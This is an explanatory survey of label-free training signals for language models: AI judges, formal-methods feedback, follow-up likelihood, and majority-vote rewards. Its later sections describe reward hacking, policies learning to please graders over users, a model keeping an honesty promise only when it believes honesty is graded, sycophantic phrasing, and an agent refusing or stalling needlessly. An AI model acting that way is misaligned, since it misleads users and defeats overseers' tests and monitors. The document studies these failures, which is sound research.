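Training on the signal gave mixed results. The researchers sampled responses to 100,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each, and ran DPO on the pairs. Each model scored its own responses, with no further training of the scorer.

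| Test | Llama 3 8B before | After | Qwen2 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.7% | 33.2% | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| WildBench, win rate against the original model | 50.0% | 57.6% | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| FLASK, average rating out of 5 | 3.76 | 3.72 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| Average on six academic tests | 0.644 | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.632 |

AlpacaEval and FLASK both use GPT-4 as the judge. For comparison, DPO on ArmoRM's rankings raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate to 41.4%, but with a different set of prompts. With that same set, follow-up likelihood gave a win rate of 32.6%.

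On FLASK, which rates 12 separate qualities, Llama's answers became more insightful (from 3.08 to 3.24) but less concise (from 3.69 to 3.23), and Qwen's changed in the same directions. In a sample answer about how US states got their names, the trained Llama model opened with "What a great question!" and ended by offering to say more about any state. One sample is weak evidence, but a signal based on expected praise might encourage this behaviour, because a flattering answer may well make "I enjoyed reading your response" more likely without being more useful.

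Habits like these can also spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent on tasks with a simulated user who sometimes withheld information, so the agent had to ask for it. The agent then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers added penalties for padding, such as needless follow-up questions and self-validation, and for holding back content by asking for clarification or refusing without good reason. These penalties reduced the unnecessary questions, but the developers relied on human labels to set their weights, measuring how precisely each penalty matched the labels.

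Further training made the follow-up score more accurate. The researchers took 100,000 written comments on model responses from an existing dataset, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in a user's voice, and trained the scoring model to produce the rewritten comments. Average accuracy on the paired benchmarks rose from 66.4% to 71.0%, and the correlation with ratings rose from 0.43 to 0.58. With the trained Llama scorer, DPO raised Qwen's AlpacaEval win rate to 34.3%. But the comments are evaluations of responses, so this version loses much of the original advantage of needing no judgements.

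Training on real replies removes the need to guess how users would react. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used people's follow-up messages to revise unsatisfactory answers, and report better personalisation and instruction-following than strong baselines. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares how probable each token of an answer is with and without the user's next message. If someone asks for only "yes" or "no" and complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words should become less probable given the complaint, and training discourages them. Neither signal is fully automated, because both methods depend on people reacting to the outputs. They could work well in a new domain, but only once people are using the model there.

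### The number of rules satisfied

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used an external check to rank driving instructions. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precise specification. The team at the University of Texas at Austin applied them to Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, in five steps:

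1. People describe the driving environment as a set of states, such as a green light with a car coming from the left, and state which changes between them are possible.
2. The language model writes several sets of instructions for a task such as turning right at a traffic light. It then rewrites each set using a fixed vocabulary of ten conditions, including "pedestrian at right", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
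3. A program converts the rewritten steps into a controller, a simple machine that chooses an action according to its current step and what it observes.
4. A model checker, a program that searches all the ways in which the controller and the environment can interact, tests the controller against 15 traffic rules.
5. The set of instructions that satisfies more rules becomes the winner, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs, of which there were about 3,000.

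The rules are in temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. One of them is

$$\Box\,(\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{turn right}).$$

It forbids a right turn at any moment when a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.

Before training, the model's instructions for a right turn were to watch the light, move forward on green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians if the road was clear, and then turn. The model checker found a sequence of events in which these instructions broke the rule above. A car could arrive from the left while the driver was checking for pedestrians, and the instructions did not include a second look left. Yang and colleagues argue that a person would be unlikely to notice this case. After training, the instructions combined the two checks, allowed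 the turn only if there was neither a car nor a pedestrian, and satisfied all 15 rules.

On average, the number of rules satisfied rose from 9 of the 15 (60%) to about 14 (over 90%). The researchers also ran the controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and checked how often they obeyed the first five rules. Controllers from the trained model obeyed each rule more often than those from the original model.

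These scores measure compliance with the rules, and a controller can comply without driving well. A car that never moves satisfies at least 12 of the 15 rules (80%), because most rules only forbid particular actions or require the car to stop. That is well above the original model's average. The ranking also counts every rule equally, so failing to set off at a green light lowers the score as much as driving straight at a pedestrian.

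The team's examples contain gaps of this kind. The improved instructions for a right turn don't mention stopping at a red light. US drivers must normally stop before turning right on red, but the closest of the 15 rules requires only that the car stop eventually, which could be after the turn. The original instructions for a left turn were to wait for the green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. They failed a rule about turning without a green arrow, presumably because the arrow could change during the wait. The trained model's version told the driver to turn as soon as the arrow was green and didn't mention oncoming traffic. It passed every rule, although many people would prefer the original advice.

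The proof also applies only to the environment that people described, and it assumes that every action succeeds. It holds on a real road only if the description includes everything that can happen there. Yang and colleagues argue that the controllers would transfer to real driving because an object-detection model was about as accurate on real photographs as on simulated images, but they did not test the controllers in a real car. The language model can also change the meaning of text when it converts it into the fixed vocabulary. In the right-turn example, "start moving forward" became "go straight".

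### Performance outside the training domain

| Method | What it rewards | Where the standard comes from | Tests on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ranking | Typicality | The policy's own samples and a measure of similarity | None among the main results |
| Follow-up likelihood | Predicted satisfaction | 60 replies written by researchers and a chat model's knowledge of conversation | General instructions and academic tests |
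| Formal-methods feedback | Compliance | People who wrote the traffic rules and described the roads | New driving tasks under the same rules |

None of these methods has been tested as clearly as in the move from Reddit posts to news articles. Follow-up likelihood comes closest, since the researchers tested the trained models on several sets of questions not used in training. But the training prompts came from a broad mixture of chat logs and instruction datasets, so most of the test instructions were probably not very different from them. The academic tests differed more. Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 62.9% to 60.1%, while Llama's barely moved. Qwen's drop is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the benefits of training extended to mathematics.

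Yang and colleagues held back some driving tasks from training, and the model came to satisfy more rules on those tasks too, so it had learned more than the answers to particular prompts. But the rules themselves stayed the same. The researchers say they expect some overfitting to the domain and see it as useful because they want a specialised model.

The fixed set of 15 rules would be inadequate on British roads, where cars drive on the left and a right turn crosses oncoming traffic. None of the rules forbids turning right in front of an oncoming car, so a controller could do that and still pass every check. Someone who knew British roads could add the missing rule in one line, and the model checker would then rank new instructions correctly on that point without human labels.

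## An AI judge in place of annotators: Google's comparison with human feedback

People can write traffic rules in logic, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. An AI judge needs only two responses and a few sentences of instructions, so in principle it can rank answers to any prompt. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google tested whether an AI judge's rankings can replace human ones. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one policy on existing human labels and another on an AI judge's labels, then asked people to evaluate the results. The human labels came from Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and Bai and colleagues' conversations.

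All the models belonged to PaLM 2, a 2023 family that is far behind current models. The judge was usually the largest version, PaLM 2 L, and the policy was always the smallest, PaLM 2 XS. The judge was trained to follow instructions but had no reinforcement learning and no special training as a judge.

### How the judge ranks two responses

The judging prompt starts with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples, then gives the source text with two numbered responses, and ends with text such as "Preferred Summary=". A program reads the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to sum to one. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, the label is 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.

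With the short instructions, the judge only had to choose the better summary. The detailed instructions resembled a guide for human annotators and defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. In some runs the judge first wrote out its reasoning, which the program added to the prompt before reading the two probabilities. These explanations were not always correct. In one, the judge criticised a summary for stating that the poster's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary mentioned her lack of a degree.

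The order of the responses also affected the verdict. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two responses and asked again, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first. PaLM 2 XS did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. The researchers therefore had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The averaged label is 0.7. If the judge instead gives 0.8 to whichever response comes first, A gets 0.8 and then 0.2, which average to 0.5. Averaging turns a verdict based purely on position into a tie, but it can't recover the preference a better judge would have.

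These averages are soft labels, which record how strongly the judge leans as well as which way. If $p$ is the label for the first response and $\Delta$ is its reward-model score minus the other's, the training loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For a label of 0.7, this is a score difference of 0.85, and for a label of 0.5, it is a difference of 0. With a hard label of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss, however doubtful the original verdict was.

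### Training with and without a reward model

In the main experiments, a reward model based on PaLM 2 XS learned from the judge's labels. The policy then trained against that reward model using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that, like PPO, raises the probability of responses that score better than expected. The human-feedback policies were trained the same way, but with human labels.

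One weakness of this process is that the reward model learns from a fixed set of responses and becomes less reliable as the policy's output changes, which is the shift that Gao and colleagues linked to over-optimisation. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a variant without a reward model, in which the judge scores every fresh response during training. The judging prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and a program averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

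$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the weighted average is 7.1. The program rescales this to lie between −1 and 1, which gives about 0.36. Direct scoring calls the judge for every sample, so the researchers used PaLM 2 XS as the judge to save computing power.

Scoring responses one at a time can order them differently from comparing them side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings of the same pair disagreed 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Random choices would disagree with a strict ranking only half the time, so the 60% presumably counts tied ratings as disagreements. The weighted average makes ties rare, but the response with the higher score may still lose a direct comparison.

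### What people preferred

Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of responses. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the responses from best to worst, with no ties.

| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against SFT | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | Summaries | 50% | 47% |
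| AI feedback against SFT | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against SFT | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | Helpful dialogue | 52% | 50% |
| AI feedback from a judge the size of the policy, against SFT | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring against SFT | Summaries | 74% | 65% |

In both tasks, the results of AI and human feedback were statistically indistinguishable. Both beat SFT, but much of their lead in summarisation came from longer summaries, which averaged 164 characters with AI feedback, 161 with human feedback and 132 with SFT. Lee and colleagues modelled how the chance of winning depended on relative length, then estimated the win rate for responses of equal length. This adjustment removed more than half of the lead over SFT for summaries, but little of it for dialogue.

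For harmless dialogue, people marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless. They found 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for SFT. This was the only task in which AI feedback clearly won. But the measure ignores usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

AI labels were also over ten times cheaper, at an estimated 6 cents per comparison against 67 cents for a human label. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers showing each pair of responses in both orders. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the judge or training the annotators.

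Training on labels from a much weaker judge worked almost as well. PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary comparisons and PaLM 2 XS on only 62.7%, yet policies trained on their labels had the same length-adjusted win rate over SFT. The reward model may have corrected some of the weaker judge's errors. After training on labels from PaLM 2 XS, it agreed with people 66.4% of the time, perhaps because fitting one model to many labels averages out random mistakes. However, the researchers measured the judge and the reward model on different comparisons.

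In another test, a small change to the judging prompt had a noticeable effect. Labels from the short prompt agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time. People preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after the length adjustment. Yet the reward model trained on the detailed prompt's labels was less accurate on human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Two policies are too few to be sure, but accuracy on existing pairs seems to be only a rough guide to how well a signal will train a policy.

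Direct scoring beat the reward model trained on the same small judge's labels in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after the length adjustment. In helpful dialogue, the policy it trained beat the starting policy 66% of the time. The judge and the starting policy were the same model, so a stronger judge can't explain the gain. The result fits Huang and colleagues' account that models recognise good responses better than they produce them.

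Lee and colleagues also report two null results. Training a reward model on both human and AI labels produced a policy that beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference could be chance. Other ways of mixing the labels may work better. The second null result came from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset in which Reddit users' votes decide which of two answers is better. On this dataset, neither human nor AI feedback meaningfully improved on SFT once the researchers corrected for length. The ties in the table come from tasks where human feedback works, but two signals can also tie because neither helps.

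### Whether AI and human labels are interchangeable

The test prompts came from held-out parts of the training datasets, so the experiment did not test a change like the move from Reddit posts to news articles. Two policies can perform equally well on Reddit posts but differ elsewhere if their reward models have learned different shortcuts. Lee and colleagues noticed possible signs of this. The human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the poster's age, where the AI-feedback policy did not. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post asked no such question. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, though a sample that small would reveal only large differences.

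Human labels also helped to build the AI judge. The researchers tried each judging prompt on 3,000–4,000 labelled comparisons per task and used the one that agreed best with people:

| Judging prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
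| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt differed by task. A developer who had labels only for summaries and reused the best summary prompt style for the other tasks would have lost 1.3 percentage points of agreement with human labels on helpfulness and 2.0 on harmlessness. Other reasonable choices lowered agreement more, and these losses too could be detected only with human labels. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 randomly sampled explanations, a technique that often improves reasoning, cut it from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%.

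The judge's 78% on summaries may also look better than it is. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had a confident preference, and people would probably agree with each other more often on those pairs. Lee and colleagues still recommend carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

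### A useful ranking or a stronger teacher

AI feedback may improve a policy mainly because the judge is stronger than the source of the answers the policy first learned to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5.

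They compared two ways of using GPT-4 to train a base model. With AI feedback, they first trained the base model to imitate the weaker GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4's rankings of answers to the other 90%. With plain imitation, they trained the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

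Training on feedback from GPT-4 worked better than training to imitate GPT-3.5, usually by a wide margin. But for every base model, training to imitate GPT-4 worked as well as the feedback method or better. When the policy had first been trained to imitate GPT-4's answers, further training on GPT-4's rankings helped little or not at all. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

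They explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality, and a student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student close to the teacher's level. Ranking the student's own answers can only favour the best of them, and hardly any are as good as the teacher's.

The formula for the best policy shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward 0.4 higher than a typical one and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the excellent answer's relative probability by $e^4$, or about 55. If the student was 1,000 times less likely to write it than the typical answer before training, it is still about 18 times less likely afterward. The reward model may also fail to give the excellent answer a high reward, because the student almost never produced one like it for the judge to rank.

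The choice of base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% after training on rankings that included its own answers, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced them. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's, so having better answers to rank did little for the weaker model.

This explanation could account for Google's summary results. The SFT model had learned to imitate summaries by Reddit users. These were a weak standard, since people preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy to imitate summaries by PaLM 2 L, which might have worked equally well. The explanation does not fit their direct-scoring result in helpful dialogue, where the judge was no stronger than the policy.

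Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. Ranking answers takes people less effort than writing them, but a language model may need more computation to read and compare two long answers than to write one. For a developer without human labels, imitating a stronger model is a serious alternative to AI ranking, since neither method needs them. It is less clear how well imitation transfers. Stiennon and colleagues found that it did worse than preference training on news articles, as did Kirk and colleagues, but the models in both studies imitated Reddit users, not a stronger model.

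### When the judge and the policy are related

Language models' bias towards their own responses, which Lambert noted, is called self-preference. It could arise if a judge tends to give higher ratings to text it would have worded the same way. A judge from the same family as the policy might then reward familiar phrasing as well as quality.

A fixed bonus for familiar text would do little harm when both responses come from the policy. If the judge adds 0.5 to both scores, their difference and ranking stay the same. The bias matters when the two responses come from different models, or when some of the policy's samples resemble the judge's writing more than others. In the second case, training pulls the policy towards the judge's style whether or not that style is better.

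Most of Google's experiment avoided the problem of a judge's bias toward its own style. The summaries that PaLM 2 L ranked came from OpenAI's models and Reddit users, and the dialogue replies came from Anthropic's models. Direct scoring was more exposed to this bias because a PaLM 2 judge scored text from a PaLM 2 policy. But people made the final comparisons, so the bias could not directly inflate the win rates.

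The same cannot be said for the results of Sharma and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote answers for the policy to imitate, ranked answers for the feedback method and judged the final test. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 will tend to sound like it, which may have helped in a test that GPT-4 judged. The experiment with Claude has the same weakness, because Claude was both the teacher and the evaluator. The researchers deliberately used one model for ranking and evaluation so that training and testing would reward the same preferences. Human raters, or a judge from an unrelated model family, could show how much of imitation's advantage remains.

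Related models may also share factual mistakes. If the judge and the policy both identify Sydney as the capital of Australia, averaging over presentation orders and asking for an explanation won't correct the error. The judge will prefer the wrong answer in either order and may generate a fluent justification for it.

### Judging work that experts find hard

Current models are far more capable than PaLM 2, but some kinds of judgement remain difficult for them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests had missed. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

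The researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. It has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on them at 77%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability does not guarantee good judgement here. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

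Swapping the order of the proposals still changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, as Google's researchers had done, but even then the models most sensitive to order tended to be the least accurate.

Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, far below chance. Preference training relies on this second kind of comparison, between responses to the same prompt. The models' explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is very small, and in ordinary preference training a direct answer is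 usually good. But the error is a consistent bias, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not correct it.

The test may underestimate both people and models. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. All the proposals also came from one model, so the benchmark can't measure self-preference.

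Models do much better when they can use experimental results to correct themselves. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed research problems and had them design experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power for experiments as the best human expert attempts to reach the same score. The two benchmarks test different skills and models, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a score from a real experiment gives a model information that *TASTE* does not provide and that an AI judge ranking open-ended work usually also lacks.

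### Policies that learn what the grader wants

Even with an accurate judge, a policy may learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that, instead of learning to do the task well. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that these two kinds of policy behave identically whenever the judge rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the judge's rewards conflict with the intended goal.

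Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewarded a feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, while users or developers wanted the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. With $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other authority, the measure is

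$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users or developers instead would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The method also passed a basic check, as the average gap rose from 33 points in an open model to 86 in a version that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards.

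The same effect appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without that tool. O3's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave well only while it believes honesty is being graded.

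These results concern training against graders in general, which include reward models built from human labels and programs that run tests, and don't isolate AI judges. According to Højmark and colleagues, a model may be graded by a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing and a monitor in deployment. But an AI judge can fill any of these roles. If similar judges fill all three, a policy that has learned to get high scores from them will pass both its tests and its monitoring, and the judges' scores will not reveal the problem.

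Newer models also show signs of this, though the evidence is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but often poor at working out what the user wants. This is one user's impression, but a developer could not detect such a failure from an AI judge's scores alone.

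## A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

Majority-vote and confidence rewards need no judge, reference answers or second model. A majority-vote reward gives a higher score to the answer that the policy produces most often, and a confidence reward gives a higher score to responses to which the policy assigns high probability. For a while, training on these rewards can work almost as well in mathematics as training on correct answers. With enough training, accuracy usually collapses while the reward keeps rising. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best models.

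### How the rewards work

For each problem, the policy writes $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and a program extracts the final answer from each. If $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, the majority-vote reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) \text{ is the most common answer among } y_1, \dots, y_N, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

GRPO then makes responses that give the winning answer more likely. That answer needs only more votes than any other, so it may have far fewer than half the votes. *TTRL* (2025) applied this reward to unlabelled test problems so that a model could adapt to them.

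Confidence rewards use the probabilities the policy gives to each token as it generates a response, rather than comparing final answers. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\pi_t$ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $U$ is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \Vert \pi_t)$ | Predictions far from uniform |
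| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Little uncertainty about each next token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Probable tokens, on average |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | A probable response as a whole |

These formulas can rank the same responses differently. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and another has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The short response has the higher total probability (0.35 against 0.006), but the long one has the higher average log probability per token (−0.05 against −0.11).

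Majority voting can go wrong in two ways, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The policy's most probable answer may be incorrect, or a different answer may win in a small sample. Collecting more votes helps only with the second problem. If a policy gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the correct answer wins the vote 65% of the time with three samples and 85% with 25. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, increasing the number of samples from three to 25 reduces the correct answer's chance of winning from 35% to 15%.

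### Why the most common answer keeps gaining

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. With a majority-vote reward, this factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for responses with the winning answer and 1 for all others. If the winning answer has a total probability of $p$ before the update, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

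Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% probability has odds of 1.5. Its odds rise to 4.08 (80%) after one round and 11.1 (92%) after two. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is correct.

These percentages apply when training fully optimises the policy in each round and then uses the result as the next reference model. In practice, each round makes a single, partial update. He and colleagues argue that such an update leaves the winning answer's probability between its old value and the fully optimised one, so the theory predicts an increase but not its size. They prove that the probability approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes at least some minimum progress.

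They checked this on four problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers made up 7–15% of the samples at the start and more than 98% after 50 steps. Most of the paper's larger experiments had no KL penalty, so $\beta$ did not set their speed, but they had the same pressure towards the winning answer.

This is the sharpening that Huang et al. described. He et al. extend the analysis to confidence rewards, but their general argument is a sketch and does not fully cover self-certainty.

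### Early gains and later collapse

In their main comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with correct answers and once with majority votes. They tested both versions on problems from three American mathematics competitions. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the model trained on majority votes began reward hacking, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

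Better settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With 32 responses per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Extra votes make the label more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards the winning answer. A light KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

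The way the model failed depended on the reward:

- **Majority voting and self-certainty** declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Probability** produced very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product.
- **Both entropy rewards** produced repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and raise the average.

He and colleagues also trained the model with the trajectory-level reward on 25 problems, one at a time, to see whether it corrected its mistakes. After each run, they checked the model's greedy answer, which it writes by always choosing the most probable next token. In 22 runs, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong as the model grew more confident. Two wrong answers became correct, and one correct answer became wrong.

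The two corrections do not require new knowledge. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss a complete response that the model rates more highly. In both cases, the highest-reward response was usually correct during training, so reinforcing it eventually changed the greedy answer too.

The time a model takes to collapse could help developers choose which model to train. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which the majority-vote reward agrees with the true reward on less than 1% of responses. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from step 14 to step 195 across seven models. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. The seven test runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

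He and colleagues describe this measure as needing no correct answers. The training needs none, but they define collapse by comparing each reward with the true one. A developer without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as a sharp fall in the number of different answers the model gives.

### Results on other tasks

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models.

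| Test | Qwen2.5 7B before | Correct answers | Majority vote | Llama 3.2 3B before | Correct answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, similar to the training problems | 49.2 | 75.1 | 71.0 | 44.4 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| AIME 2025, harder mathematics | 1.7 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 4.6 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 40.6 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 48.4 |
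| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 44.0 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 33.9 |
| Average of all nine tests | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 |

On average, rewarding majority answers worked nearly as well as rewarding correct ones, and the benefits extended to programming, which was not part of the training. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. He et al. cite research that attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the expected output format, and the low starting scores in programming would leave plenty of room for that. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers helped Qwen much more than rewarding majority answers did. Llama became worse at following instructions with either reward, so that loss was not specific to voting.

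These results also depend on knowing when to stop. When a method collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported the version of the model that scored best on a labelled validation set. A developer without labels could not choose the stopping point this way.

### Small training sets and wrong votes

He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always using 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 128 or fewer problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The result held in three repeat runs each with 32, 128 and 512 problems.

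They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour on those problems without much effect on its behaviour elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

This makes test-time training one of the more promising uses of majority voting. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024, without collapse. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its average accuracy reached 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples. The training therefore did more than teach the model to give its original majority answer every time. The model trained on the test questions, though not on their answers, so this is not zero-shot generalisation.

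Training on wrong majority votes also improved a model's results on other problems. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, all the majority answers were still wrong, but the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

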